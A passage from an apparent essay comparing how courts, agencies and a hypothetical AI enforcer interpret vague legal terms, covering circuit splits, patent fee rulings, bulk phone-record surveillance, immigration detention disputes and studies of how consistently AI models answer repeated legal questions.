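| Securities | 21 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| All four | 151 | 39 | 6 | 1 | 105 |

The unresolved splits had lasted 20 years on average. In the oldest, which dated from 1962, one appeals court disagreed with seven others about what evidence courts may use to interpret union contracts. Even among the 46 splits that ended, half lasted six years or more.

That is much slower than the three years that Beim and Rader report, probably because the two studies' splits were chosen differently. Shauku counted splits that were active during a certain period, and a split that lasts for decades is more likely to be active in any given period than one that ends in a year. Beim and Rader followed splits from the start, which avoids this bias, but they could not follow the later ones for ten years. In both studies, most splits went unresolved for a long time. The courts can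 therefore expose a doubtful reading without anyone correcting it, although an unresolved split keeps the reading out of the regions that rejected it.

Shauku also looked for signs that courts learn from conflict. If they do, most splits should end, and they should end after several courts have had time to consider the question. The winning side should also tend to be the court that broke away (which may have noticed something the first court missed), the courts with the most experience in the subject, or the majority. Shauku found little evidence of learning and concluded that percolation looks more like an excuse for a system that needs reform. Shauku did not measure whether the final rulings were better, so conflict may have improved some of them. Conflict can also bring a disputed reading up for correction even if courts learn nothing from it, since the Supreme Court settled 39 of these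 disputes.

### Does the country need one answer?

Frost would leave many conflicting rulings in place. Frost argues that when Congress passes an ambiguous statute, it gives judges some discretion, and judges who reach different reasonable readings are using it. Regional differences may even suit a country that was already divided about the law. Companies that work in several states already cope with different state laws. Frost wonders why the Supreme Court needed to settle whether lawyers could serve a complaint by fax, or whether they could type the signature on a notice of appeal.

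Frost argues that Congress should decide when a statute needs a single meaning, and that the Court should tolerate reasonable disagreements that cause no serious disruption or inequality. The argument covers statutes and regulations but not the Constitution.

The best reply is that many splits do cause serious inequality. A split over fax rules may hurt nobody, but it matters a great deal if the same conduct is a crime in one region and legal in another. Shauku classed a split as significant if the disputed question could decide a case or systematically favoured one side. By that test, about 42 per cent of the 151 splits were both significant and unresolved. Splits also create a problem when an agency can choose where to bring its cases, because it may prefer regions where courts read its powers broadly. Leaving the split alone would then let the broadest reading govern more and more cases.

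Frost's argument also relied on an analogy that has since weakened. In *Chevron* (1984), the Supreme Court told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, and Frost wanted the justices to treat lower courts similarly. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024) and held that judges must find the best reading, not merely a permissible one. But it also saw little value in a uniform reading that is wrong, which supports Frost. In *Uncompelling Uniformity*, Sandler uses that passage to argue that appeals courts should stop trying to agree with one another.

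### When agreement means little

Judges disagree about how strongly agreement among courts supports a reading. In *United States v. Tinklenberg* (2011), a case about deadlines for criminal trials, the Supreme Court said that the near-unanimity of the appeals courts deserved "strong consideration". Justice Antonin Scalia replied that the courts had agreed because the text was clear. Both views assume that the courts reached their conclusions independently.

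In the 1900 patent case *Mast, Foos & Co. v. Stover Manufacturing Co.*, the Supreme Court warned that if courts had to follow each other, one court's careless ruling would gain weight with each repetition "until the whole country was tied down to an unsound principle". According to Coenen and Davis, another court that year called the custom of deferring to other courts "pernicious". That court thought open conflict was more likely than polite agreement to make the Supreme Court act.

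Suppose each court has a 70 per cent chance of reading a term correctly when it judges alone. If seven courts decide independently, all seven will be wrong only about once in 4,600 questions. Now suppose each court can see how earlier courts ruled, but not why. If the first two agree, a third court that leans the other way has two views against its own, so it sensibly follows them, and so does every later court. All seven are then wrong whenever the first two are, which happens 9 per cent of the time. The last five rulings look like extra support but add no information. Economists call this an informational cascade.

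Real courts publish their reasons, so a later court can spot a bad argument. Taboni (2025), in *The Path of Law*, tested whether courts decide independently. The study covers 239 questions that were new to the appeals courts, in criminal law, search and seizure, and freedom of speech. Courts split on 35 per cent of them. The second court to rule disagreed with the first about one time in five. If the first six courts agreed, the chance that the seventh would disagree was below 5 per cent.

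That decline could also occur without copying, because hard questions may divide courts early and leave only easy ones for the seventh court. Taboni therefore also looked at questions on which all but one court agreed. If courts ignored one another, the lone court would be equally likely to appear at any point in the sequence. But it tended to come early, which suggests that the growing majority influenced later courts.

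They may have been persuaded by good arguments, or may simply have deferred. Sandler shows that some courts defer as a matter of policy. In 2019, for example, the Tenth Circuit said that a court should not create a split merely because it finds the contrary arguments "marginally better". This policy suppresses splits in close cases, where a second opinion would be most useful. Sandler also cites *Sachs v. Republic of Austria*, in which the Ninth Circuit relied on two other appeals courts and saw no compelling reason to disagree with them. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Ninth Circuit two years later, but on a different point, so the reversal does not show that the three courts had copied a mistake.

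A ruling is more informative to other courts when it goes against the politics of the court that made it. If a relatively liberal court rules for the prosecution, a more conservative court has good reason to think that it would have done the same. Taboni found that after such rulings, the second court was less likely to disagree the further it was politically from the first. When the first court ruled as its politics would predict, greater distance made disagreement more likely. At a typical distance between liberal and conservative panels, whether the first court ruled with or against its politics changed the chance of disagreement by about 10 percentage points.

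Courts may also agree because they are following the same hint from a higher court. Coenen and Davis take an example from the legal scholar Neil Siegel. In 2013, the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against recognising same-sex marriages, and its reasoning seemed to count against state bans too. Several lower courts cited that decision when they struck down state bans. In 2015, the justices struck down such bans nationwide and cited the lower courts' rulings in support. Because those rulings had drawn on the justices' own earlier decision, they were not independent evidence that the justices had been right.

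### What *Trump v. CASA* changed

Percolation works only if the first ruling leaves the question open for other courts. Until recently, a single district judge could order the federal government to stop applying a policy to anyone in the country. Coenen and Davis note that Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch complained that these nationwide injunctions kept lower courts from expressing different views.

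In June 2025, in *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that universal injunctions probably exceed the power that Congress has given federal courts. The case concerned President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States, but the justices did not decide whether that order was constitutional. They held that an injunction should go no further than needed to give complete relief to the people, organisations or states that sued. The majority relied mainly on the historical powers of courts, not on the benefits of percolation.

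The decision should allow more courts to rule on a new policy before any one of them blocks it everywhere, which could produce more conflicting rulings and competing arguments. But if the executive branch reads a term too broadly, it can apply that reading nationwide from the first day, while each judge who rejects it may protect only those who sued.

At the oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan pointed out that if the government loses every case, there is no split, and the winners have no reason to appeal. The government could also choose not to appeal and keep applying its policy to everyone who had not sued. *United States v. Mendoza* (1984) makes this easier because it generally lets the government argue a point again after losing it to someone else. Coenen and Davis recount that the Court justified that rule partly as a way to preserve percolation. An appeals court's precedent still binds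 the trial judges in its region, so people there can win quickly if they sue.

Class actions offer a partial way round the ruling, since one lawsuit can represent everyone a policy affects. Within two weeks of *CASA*, a judge in New Hampshire blocked the citizenship order for a nationwide class of children. A nationwide class action can cut percolation short just as an injunction can, and the Supreme Court warned of this in 1979. Coenen and Davis think percolation may justify refusing nationwide relief in a particular case, but doesn't justify a general ban.

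### Sentencing judges who depart from the guidelines

Judges can also signal a problem without creating conflicting precedents. Federal courts report their sentences, and the reasons for them, to the Sentencing Commission, which writes the advisory guidelines and can submit proposed changes to Congress. If many judges depart from the same guideline, the Commission can see the pattern in its data, even if nobody appeals.

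For example, the guideline for people who return to the United States illegally after deportation used to add 16 levels to the score that determines a sentence for certain past offences, including a "crime of violence". The Commission reported in 2015 that only 31.3 per cent of people who received this increase got a sentence within the recommended range, compared with 92.7 per cent of those with no increase for past crimes. Prosecutors caused part of the gap by offering shorter sentences in exchange for quick guilty pleas, so the figures overstate how often judges rejected the guideline on their own initiative.

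In 2016 the Commission replaced the 16-level increase with a scale based mainly on the length of a person's earlier sentences. It thought the old increase was often too severe and wanted to end years of litigation about which crimes fitted the old categories. Judges applying this guideline now rarely need to decide what counts as a "crime of violence".

Departure rates can also reveal a shared drift like the one in Oklahoma City, which would produce no circuit split. They can do this because the Commission compares each sentence with the written guideline as well as with other judges' sentences.

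## What happened when one human body read a term for a whole country?

Courts can contradict one another only when more than one may rule on a question. In a few areas of American law, a single body interprets a term for the whole country, and such a body is the closest human equivalent of a single AI interpreter. These bodies have adopted disputed readings in patent law, national security surveillance and immigration detention. The people who objected to those readings had very different chances of getting another court to review them.

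### Patent law: "exceptional cases"

Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. But since 1952, a patent statute has allowed judges to award fees to the winner "in exceptional cases", without defining "exceptional". In 1974, Congress put an identical provision into the Lanham Act, the main federal trademark law, as the Department of Justice noted in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner* (2013).

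Until 1982, the regional appeals courts read both provisions. Congress then sent all patent appeals to a new court, the Federal Circuit, and left trademark appeals where they were. This created something close to an experiment, in which one court read the phrase for every patent case in the country while a dozen courts read it in trademark cases.

Congress had good reasons to want a single patent court. According to *Percolation, Uniformity, and Coherent Adjudication* (Dreyfuss, 2013), some regional courts had been more than four times as hospitable to patents as others, so litigants shopped for a friendly one. Daniel Meador, one of the new court's main architects, thought settling a statute's meaning was more important than settling it correctly. He called percolation "a euphemism for incoherence" where judges were interpreting statutes. Others worried that judges who saw little except patents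 would treat them as the answer to every problem, or that industries with many patents would capture the court. Congress therefore gave the court some unrelated cases and kept its decisions subject to Supreme Court review.

Justice Sotomayor (2014) recounts in *Octane Fitness, LLC v. ICON Health & Fitness, Inc.* that for thirty years the regional courts weighed all the circumstances before deciding whether a patent case was exceptional. The Federal Circuit told trial judges to do the same for two more decades before it went wrong.

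In 2005, the court replaced that approach with a strict test. Unless the losing patent owner had committed misconduct, such as obtaining the patent by fraud, the winner could recover fees only by proving that the claim was so unreasonable that no reasonable litigant could have expected it to succeed, and that the owner knew this. The winner had to prove both by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than judges usually apply in civil cases.

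The reading changed abruptly, with no gradual drift beforehand. The court had taken the two-part test from antitrust law, where it serves a different purpose. A company that sues a competitor is normally immune from antitrust liability for the lawsuit, because people have a constitutional right to petition the government. The test denies that immunity to sham lawsuits. A patent owner who may have to pay the other side's lawyers faces a much milder threat than antitrust liability, so there was little reason to protect patent owners as strongly.

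Every trial judge with a patent case had to apply the new test. In one case, ICON, a maker of exercise machines, accused another maker, Octane Fitness, of copying a patented design that ICON had never sold. ICON lost, but the judge refused to award Octane its attorney's fees because ICON's arguments, though wrong, were not frivolous. Octane asked the Federal Circuit in 2012 for a less restrictive test, but the court declined to revisit a standard it considered settled.

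The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that standard in 2014. Sotomayor began with dictionaries, which in 1952 defined "exceptional" as uncommon or out of the ordinary. A case can be uncommon because one side's position is unusually weak or because that side litigates unreasonably, and a judge may consider everything relevant to either. Sotomayor added that the strict test made the provision nearly useless, since judges could already order a party to pay the other side's fees for acting in bad faith.

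In trademark cases, meanwhile, practically every regional court had its own method, according to Bijanki's *Redefining Attorney-Fee Shifting Under the Lanham Act*, and a major disagreement was whether the winner had to prove bad faith. In 1985 the appeals court in Washington, D.C., had held that "exceptional" meant "uncommon" and that something less than bad faith could be enough. Sotomayor twice cited that opinion, which Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote and Antonin Scalia joined before either reached the Supreme Court.

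Overall, the trademark readings were less uniform than the Federal Circuit's but closer to what the Supreme Court eventually held. Some courts in trademark cases also mistakenly required bad faith, but having many courts kept a better reading in use. The Department of Justice could cite practice in trademark and copyright cases when it argued that the Federal Circuit was wrong.

### How a mistake surfaces when no other court can rule

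The patent court's reading went uncorrected for nine years, although the 2005 opinion was public. Other appeals courts couldn't contradict it in a patent case, so no circuit split could arise to draw the Supreme Court's attention.

In *Certiorari, Universality, and a Patent Puzzle*, Narechania (2018) examined every petition on the Supreme Court's patent docket from the 1982 term to the 2016 term to learn how the Court chooses patent cases without that signal. The justices often seemed to look for a "field split", Narechania's term for when patent law and another area of law apply the same general rule differently. For example, both patent and copyright law have a defence against people who wait too long to sue, and a difference between the two could make the Court more likely to take a case.

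A field split attracts less attention than a circuit split. A company that sells products in several states notices when one federal law has two meanings, but few people are troubled if "exceptional" means one thing for patents and another for trademarks. The 1985 trademark ruling was twenty years old when the patent court adopted its strict test, and both readings remained in force for nine more years. Narechania also found no obvious sign that the justices look for field splits outside patent law, so other specialised bodies may get even less scrutiny.

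The delay affected many cases. Vishnubhakat (2014), in *What Patent Attorney Fee Awards Really Look Like*, analysed more than 200 fee orders from 2003 to 2013, and the strict test applied for most of that period. Those orders do not cover cases in which companies paid to settle a weak claim because they had little hope of recovering the cost of fighting it.

The comparison is limited evidence about mission creep. The patent court made a category too small, so its mistake shows that a single interpreter can keep a bad reading for years, but not that a single interpreter tends to expand its terms. The comparison also covers only one phrase, and the court might have done better with others. Judging the courts by the justices' answer slightly favours the trademark courts, since the justices used one of those courts' rulings to reach it.

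Dreyfuss reports that the Supreme Court heard only eight patent cases in the Federal Circuit's first fifteen years, but 28 in roughly the next fifteen. In more than 80 per cent of those 28, it reversed the lower court or seriously questioned its approach. The justices reverse most of the decisions they choose to review, so this figure is less damaging to the Federal Circuit than it sounds. The legal scholar Ronald Mann has suggested that the rise in patent cases may also reflect a general growth of interest in intellectual property.

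Dreyfuss also observes that a single court did not guarantee consistent law. On several questions the Federal Circuit swung between extremes, and on others it never settled on an approach. Supreme Court review did not necessarily fix this, because the justices usually stated a general principle and left the details to the court whose decision they had just criticised. No other appeals court could try a different solution.

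### Surveillance law: "relevant"

Patent lawyers could read the test that governed them, but for seven years the public did not know how the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had interpreted the word "relevant".

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears government requests for national security surveillance. Its eleven judges are federal trial judges with life tenure. The chief justice picks them to serve part-time on the court for up to seven years. The court usually meets in secret and hears only from the government.

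After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act. Section 215, as amended in 2006, let the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) obtain business records if it had reasonable grounds to believe they were "relevant" to an authorised terrorism or intelligence investigation. A hotel bill paid by a suspect would plainly qualify. In May 2006, a judge of the surveillance court approved the daily delivery, under Section 215, of phone companies' call records in bulk. The records, most of which belonged to people nobody suspected of anything, listed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

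The government argued that its analysts could not know in advance which calls would link one terrorist to another. It said the whole collection was relevant because analysts needed all of it to search it. The court attached conditions to offset this broad reading of "relevant". Analysts could start a search only from a phone number they reasonably suspected was linked to terrorism, and they had to delete records after five years.

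The argument is too broad because it applies to nearly any kind of record. Bank transfers, train tickets and medical files might also reveal an unknown conspirator if an agency held all of them. "Relevant" would then exclude very little, and only the judges' conditions would protect people who had no connection to a suspect.

The surveillance court had to renew its approval about every 90 days. By the end of 2013, fifteen of its judges had approved the programme, about 35 times in total. Their opinions were not independent, because each judge saw that colleagues had already approved the programme, and no opposing lawyer explained why they might have been wrong. The court did not fully explain in writing why the phone records were relevant until August 2013, so for years a new judge had no detailed reasoning from a colleague to criticise. The court had also accepted a similar argument about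 internet records in 2004, under a different statute.

The judges did push back when the National Security Agency (NSA), which held the phone records, broke their conditions. In 2009, they learned that the agency had been checking the records every day against a list of numbers, most of which did not meet the court's standard of suspicion. The court tightened its control over searches for several months, but nothing in this process prompted it to reconsider whether the statute allowed the collection at all.

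In 2011, Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned publicly that the government had a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act that would shock people. Secrecy rules kept them from describing the interpretation, and Congress extended the law that year without changing it.

People outside the government could not get a court to consider the question either. To sue, a person must show that the government has harmed them, but nobody could prove that the NSA held their records. In February 2013, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance programme on similar grounds. The phone companies knew about the orders and could have contested them, but by the summer of 2013 none had.

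### What changed after the leak

In June 2013, *The Guardian* published one of the court's orders, which the NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The order named a phone company whose customers included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU could now show that the government was collecting its records, and it sued within a week.

Judges outside the surveillance court soon disagreed about whether the programme was lawful. On 16 December 2013, Judge Richard Leon in Washington held that it probably violated the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches, but that he had no power to review how the government read the statute. Eleven days later, Judge William Pauley in New York held that the programme was lawful and would have accepted the broad reading of "relevant". In January 2014, three of the five members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent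 federal agency, concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme.

The federal appeals court in New York overturned Pauley's decision in May 2015. It held that records must be relevant to a particular investigation, whereas the government was in effect treating all its counterterrorism work as one investigation. The government argued that Congress had approved the broad reading by extending the law in 2010 and 2011. The judges thought Congress could hardly have endorsed an interpretation that the public and many of its members did not know about.

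This ruling did not end the programme. The appeals court in New York declined to order a halt because Section 215 was about to expire and Congress was already debating a replacement. In June 2015, Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which banned bulk collection after a transition of about six months. A surveillance court judge then allowed collection to resume for those months, disagreeing with the appeals court and noting that its rulings did not bind the surveillance court. Collection stopped in November 2015, nine and a half years after it began.

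An expansive reading lasted seven years while only one court knew of it. Less than two years after the leak, an appeals court publicly rejected it. The reading was at least arguable, since an independent trial judge accepted it after hearing both sides. But the leak exposed it to criticism that fifteen tenured judges had not had to answer.

### Immigration law: "seeking admission"

The current dispute over immigration detention became public much faster. It concerns two provisions that Congress enacted in 1996, which the Congressional Research Service's *Mandatory Detention During Removal Proceedings* (2026) explains in detail.

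One provision lets the government detain people while it tries to deport them, but they can ask an immigration judge for release on bond. They usually have to persuade the judge that they are not dangerous and won't flee. The other provision requires detention and allows no bond hearing. It covers an "applicant for admission" if an officer decides that the person is "seeking admission" and is not clearly entitled to it.

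The statute defines "applicant for admission" to include anyone in the United States who has not been lawfully admitted, even someone who crossed the border undetected twenty years ago and has never applied for anything. It does not define "seeking admission". For nearly thirty years, the government required detention mainly for people arriving at the border, while those already living in the country could ask for bond.

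In July 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and detains people for deportation, reportedly told its staff that both groups would face mandatory detention. On 5 September, the Board of Immigration Appeals adopted the same reading in *Matter of Yajure Hurtado*. The Board, part of the Justice Department, is the highest administrative body that interprets immigration law, and its published decisions bind immigration judges nationwide.

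The man in the case, a Venezuelan who had crossed the border in November 2022, agreed that he was an "applicant for admission" under the statute's definition, but argued that after nearly three years in the country he was not "seeking admission". The Board thought the text was clear and held that the length of time someone had lived in the United States made no difference. Its ruling barred immigration judges from holding bond hearings for people in his position. ACLU lawyers estimate that the reading could affect millions of people, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Supreme Court grants review of Trump administration's mandatory detention policy for immigrants* (2026).

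### The arguments on each side

The main legal question is whether "seeking admission" adds a requirement or merely restates "applicant for admission". The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, accepted the government's view that the phrases mean the same thing. It compared an immigrant to a college applicant, who is still seeking admission while waiting for an answer, whether or not they do anything more. The court also found places where the statute seems to use the two phrases interchangeably.

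Courts on the other side rejected the comparison because the student has actually applied. The appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, held that the law requires detention only for someone who is both an applicant for admission and "presently pursuing lawful entry". On that reading, it covers somebody at a border post, or caught soon after crossing, but not somebody who has been living in Massachusetts for twenty years.

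The government also relies on the purpose of the 1996 law. Judge Wilson (2026), in *Sosnava Rodriguez v. Vergara*, describes the earlier system, under which people who presented themselves to officials at the border had to stay in detention, while those who evaded inspection could ask for bond. Congress disliked rewarding people for doing so, and the government argues that giving long-term residents bond hearings restores part of that advantage. The Board, the Fifth Circuit and the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota and six other states, all accepted some version of this argument.

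The strongest evidence against the government may be that for 29 years, administrations of both parties, including President Trump's first, applied the law differently. The Second Circuit thought this practice would weigh strongly against the new reading even if the text were unclear. The Fifth Circuit replied that years of practice cannot justify an interpretation that contradicts the words of the statute.

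The Laken Riley Act, which Congress passed in 2025, also creates a difficulty for the government. It requires detention for people who entered unlawfully and have committed certain crimes. If everyone who entered unlawfully already faced mandatory detention, Congress would have had little reason to single out those people. The Fifth and Eighth Circuits answered that the provision the Act amended also covers some people who entered lawfully, and removes a form of temporary release that others can still receive. They added that Congress passed the Act while the government was still following its old practice. That timing explains why Congress thought the Act necessary, but it also suggests that Congress took the old reading for granted.

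Finally, some courts worried that detaining so many people without individual hearings would violate due process. The Second Circuit said it would avoid a reading that raised a serious constitutional problem, and the Sixth Circuit held that denying the hearings was unconstitutional.

### How hundreds of judges came to disagree

Immigration judges could not reject the Board's ruling, so detainees filed habeas corpus petitions in the ordinary federal courts. These petitions ask a judge to make the government justify holding someone. The 1996 legislation prevents judges from protecting everybody in detention with one injunction, so nearly all detainees had to bring their own cases. In *The Attorney General Jumps the Shark (Again)*, the law professor Vladeck says that more than 97,000 immigration habeas petitions have been filed since January 2025.

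This produced an unusually large record of independent opinions on one phrase. Vladeck reports counts by the news site Politico of how many federal district judges took each side:

| Date in 2026 | Judges who rejected the reading | Judges who accepted it | Share who rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 308 | 14 | 96% |
| February | 373 | 28 | 93% |
| August | 469 | about 54 | 90% |

The later figures do not reflect only judges' independent views. Some judges in the Fifth and Eighth Circuits may have accepted the reading only because their appeals court already had, and judges also read one another's opinions. But political opposition to the president does not easily explain the result, since the January majority included 33 Trump appointees and 48 appointees of earlier Republican presidents.

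However, the president's appointments seemed to matter. Eleven of the fourteen judges who had accepted the reading by January were Trump appointees. In detention cases generally, the seventeen judges confirmed during Trump's second term sided with ICE more than 60 per cent of the time, about twice the rate of those from his first term. Although judges with life tenure do not have to obey the president, a president can choose judges who are likely to agree.

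By 17 November 2026, district courts had ruled in more than 26,600 cases about ICE's detention practices, and the government had lost about 83 per cent. Some of these cases concerned issues other than the mandatory detention rule. In October, when the total was lower, Talking Points Memo's *Hundreds of Judges Found Trump's Mass Detention Scheme Unlawful* reported that two-thirds of the government's losses involved the rule.

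By October, nine of the eleven numbered circuits had agreed with the trial judges and rejected the government's reading, while two had accepted it. The appeals court for the District of Columbia had not ruled, because the district has no immigration jail.

### What the split has and has not changed

The Supreme Court will decide the question in the case of Ricardo Aparecido Barbosa da Cunha, a Brazilian who crossed the border about twenty years ago, applied for asylum in 2016 and runs a small construction business. Immigration agents arrested him in Massachusetts in September 2025 as he drove to work. A district judge in western New York ordered a bond hearing, and he was free by October. The Second Circuit upheld that order on 28 April 2026. The Supreme Court's docket shows that the government asked for review on 23 July and that the justices agreed on 1 October.

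The Supreme Court should hear arguments early in 2027 and rule by the end of June, according to The Korea Times' *US Supreme Court to review indefinite immigrant detention* (2026). If it keeps to that schedule, the country will have one answer within 22 months of the Board's decision. That is quicker than most circuit splits are resolved, but still a long time for someone to be detained. In July 2026, the government was holding about 66,000 people in immigration detention of all kinds.

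A person's right to a hearing now depends on where the government holds them. The administration complained to the justices of an "unworkable patchwork", in which people in the same position stay locked up in some regions and often go free in others. This is a real drawback of having many courts, but it mainly hurts detainees in the Fifth and Eighth Circuits. The administration could also reduce the patchwork by returning to its earlier practice.

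The government also has some control over which court hears a case, because a detainee generally has to file a habeas petition in the district where they are held, and ICE decides where that is. FOX 9's *Can ICE hold detainees indefinitely?* reports that ICE sent many people from its Minnesota operation to Texas, which is in the Fifth Circuit. The broad reading can therefore affect more people than its support in two circuits suggests.

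Judges in those two circuits looked for other grounds to help detainees. FOX 9 found that most detainees in Minnesota still won release or a bond hearing after the Eighth Circuit's ruling. Some showed that their arrest had been unconstitutional, and others showed that ICE had not followed its own procedures. These decisions helped those detainees but did not narrow the disputed phrase.

In Texas, trial judges accepted that the statute required detention but held that the Constitution still guaranteed a hearing. Their rulings freed three men who had lived in the country for well over a decade. In July 2026, a panel of the Fifth Circuit agreed with the judges and required hearings within 90 days. The full court then reheard the case on its own initiative and reversed the decision on 23 October. As Wilson explained, the full court found no constitutional right to an individual hearing on dangerousness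 or flight risk before this kind of detention. The ruling closed the main alternative route for detainees in the region, at least until the Supreme Court rules.

### Many officials, one reading

Even when many officials decide ordinary cases very differently, they may not be free to disagree about what a term means. Several hundred immigration judges work in dozens of cities, and they differ enormously in how often they grant asylum. After September 2025, however, they all had to apply the same reading of "seeking admission", because the Board had bound them to it. Their superiors could also dismiss them.

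The federal district judges, by contrast, did not work for the attorney general or have to follow the Board, and at first most had no appeals court ruling to follow either. Within months, hundreds had publicly rejected a reading that the immigration judges had to apply. Both groups were large, so the important difference was the district judges' independence.

The surveillance court complicates this explanation, because its judges had the same life tenure as the judges who later disagreed with them. Fifteen of them approved the phone programme without visible disagreement. They heard only one side, worked in secret and knew their colleagues had already approved it. Freedom from a superior was not enough without opposing lawyers and published opinions that others could criticise. The Federal Circuit had tenured judges, opposing lawyers and published opinions, but no other appeals court could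 give a different answer in a patent case.

| | Patent fees | Phone records | Immigration detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed words | "exceptional cases" | "relevant" | "seeking admission" |
| Body that read them for the country | Federal Circuit | Surveillance court | Board of Immigration Appeals |
| Effect of the reading | Fewer fee awards | More collection | More detention without bond hearings |
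| Adopted | 2005 | May 2006 | September 2025 |
| When other courts could examine it | Only the Supreme Court could | After the leak of June 2013 | Immediately |
| Outcome | Supreme Court rejected it in 2014 | Appeals court rejected it in May 2015; collection ended in November | Supreme Court ruling expected by June 2027 |

These examples cannot show how often single interpreters make mistakes, because people study them only after somebody has fought over the reading, and a body that reads its terms sensibly for decades attracts much less attention. The dates are more useful as evidence of how disputes come to light. An appeals court rejected the phone programme within 23 months of it becoming public, and the detention dispute may take 22 months from start to finish. The long delays came when nobody outside the surveillance court could examine its reading, and when no second appeals court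 could rule on patent fees.

Many copies of one AI system would resemble the immigration judges more than the district judges. If the night watchman assigned a separate copy to every border, the copies might assess local facts differently, but a shared instruction about "aggression" would lead them all to read the term the same way. A million of their decisions would not be independent evidence that the reading was right. Machines have already applied a single mistaken rule to very large numbers of people, and those who tried to challenge it faced similar problems.

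Independent courts also need someone to bring them a case, which could make the detention dispute awkward for either side. If the Supreme Court accepts the government's reading, then immigration officials across the country applied the same wrong reading for 29 years and no court corrected it. The detainees who got bond hearings had no reason to complain, and the government could have argued for a broader reading at any time but was content with the narrow one.

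## How consistently, and how broadly, do AI systems read vague terms?

Copies of one AI system would resemble immigration judges bound by a single ruling only if the system read each term the same way every time. Today's systems often don't. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* recounts how a federal appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, considered in 2024 whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Newsom asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning and found the answer helpful, although it did not decide the case. Another judge with the same question might have received a different answer, because chance, the question's wording, the surrounding material and the model version can all affect the result.

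### Asking the same question twice

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring the more probable ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same question should always produce the same answer.

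It may still not do so, because of rounding. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the number it handles at once can affect the order in which its chips add up long lists of rounded numbers. A different order can change the total slightly. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that change can reverse their ranking, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on the token it picked. The verdict in a case can therefore depend on how busy the server was.

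Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, measured this kind of variation on a task much like applying a mandate. Seven models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judged whether documents about blood glucose meters met a written requirement, answering that they did, that they did not, or that it was impossible to tell. Suzuki ran each model through two commercial services and sent each of the 14 combinations the same 70 requests five times on each of two days. Twelve of the 14 changed their verdict on at least one request when it was repeated.

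One requirement was a study with at least two meters and at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. In five runs on the same day, Claude Opus 5.5 answered once that the documents met this requirement, once that they did not, and three times that it could not tell. It based the yes and the no on different studies in the same document.

| Model and service | Requests with more than one verdict in a day, out of 70 | Average chance that two runs disagree |
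|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, either Google service | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | 6 | 4.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Microsoft Azure | 10 | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic | 11 | 8.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Microsoft Azure | 18 | 13.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, Suzuki's own server | 0 | 0% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts did not vary within a day. But between the first day and the second, it changed its verdict on one request through one Google service and on two through the other, although the model's name was the same.

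Models varied more in the evidence they quoted than in their verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 requests but cited different passages on 23. Courts correct one another partly by answering published reasons, but a state that rebuts the grounds for one AI ruling might find that the next run reaches the same verdict on other grounds.

For most of the 14 combinations, customers could not remove randomness by setting the temperature to zero. Eight rejected that setting, and according to Google's documentation, its four ignore it. Suzuki did remove the variation from Gemma 4 31B, a model anyone can download, by using software whose results don't depend on how many requests arrive together. Across 700 answers over two days, each request always got the same answer. With that feature off and eight streams of requests arriving at once, the verdict changed on 5 of the 70 requests.

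The feature made the run take 18 per cent longer, and it guarantees the same answers only on a fixed set-up, since another type of chip can still change them. A night watchman that ran in several data centres might read a borderline incident differently depending on which centre handled it, unless they all used the same equipment.

Tests on legal questions show how much the variation depends on the task. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) describes 12,000 tests of four older models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The researcher ran each task 1,000 times, with settings meant to make the answers as consistent as possible.

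| Task | Consistency on simpler versions | Consistency on more complex versions |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about the law | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Applying legal principles to new facts | 62–92% | 17–61% |
| Finding and citing authorities | 21–75% | below 26% |

Applying a mandate is closest to the middle row. But the study counted answers as consistent only if both their reasoning and their conclusions matched, so the models reversed their verdicts less often than the low figures might suggest. Long tasks give more chances to diverge. If each of ten steps came out the same way 95 per cent of the time, all ten would do so only about 60 per cent of the time.

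In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme drew 500 questions from federal appeals in which one judge dissented. They found that leading models of the time sometimes changed their answers to identical questions, even at temperature zero. An enforcer's borderline cases would be more like these questions than like multiple-choice ones.

People are inconsistent too, but in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model agreed with itself less than two human experts agreed with each other. The model identified the legal issues in 50 court judgments twice, under identical settings. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, its two runs scored 78 against each other, while the two experts scored 88. The task was to find issues in a text, not to rule on them, so the result may not apply to rulings.

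National Law Review's article argues that human inconsistency tends to follow identifiable patterns, whereas a model's looks like random noise. Noise alone does not widen a term, but people could exploit it by resubmitting requests. If a system approves a doubtful request one time in ten, a ministry allowed to submit it twenty times has an 88 per cent chance of at least one approval, much as if it had twenty officials to choose from.

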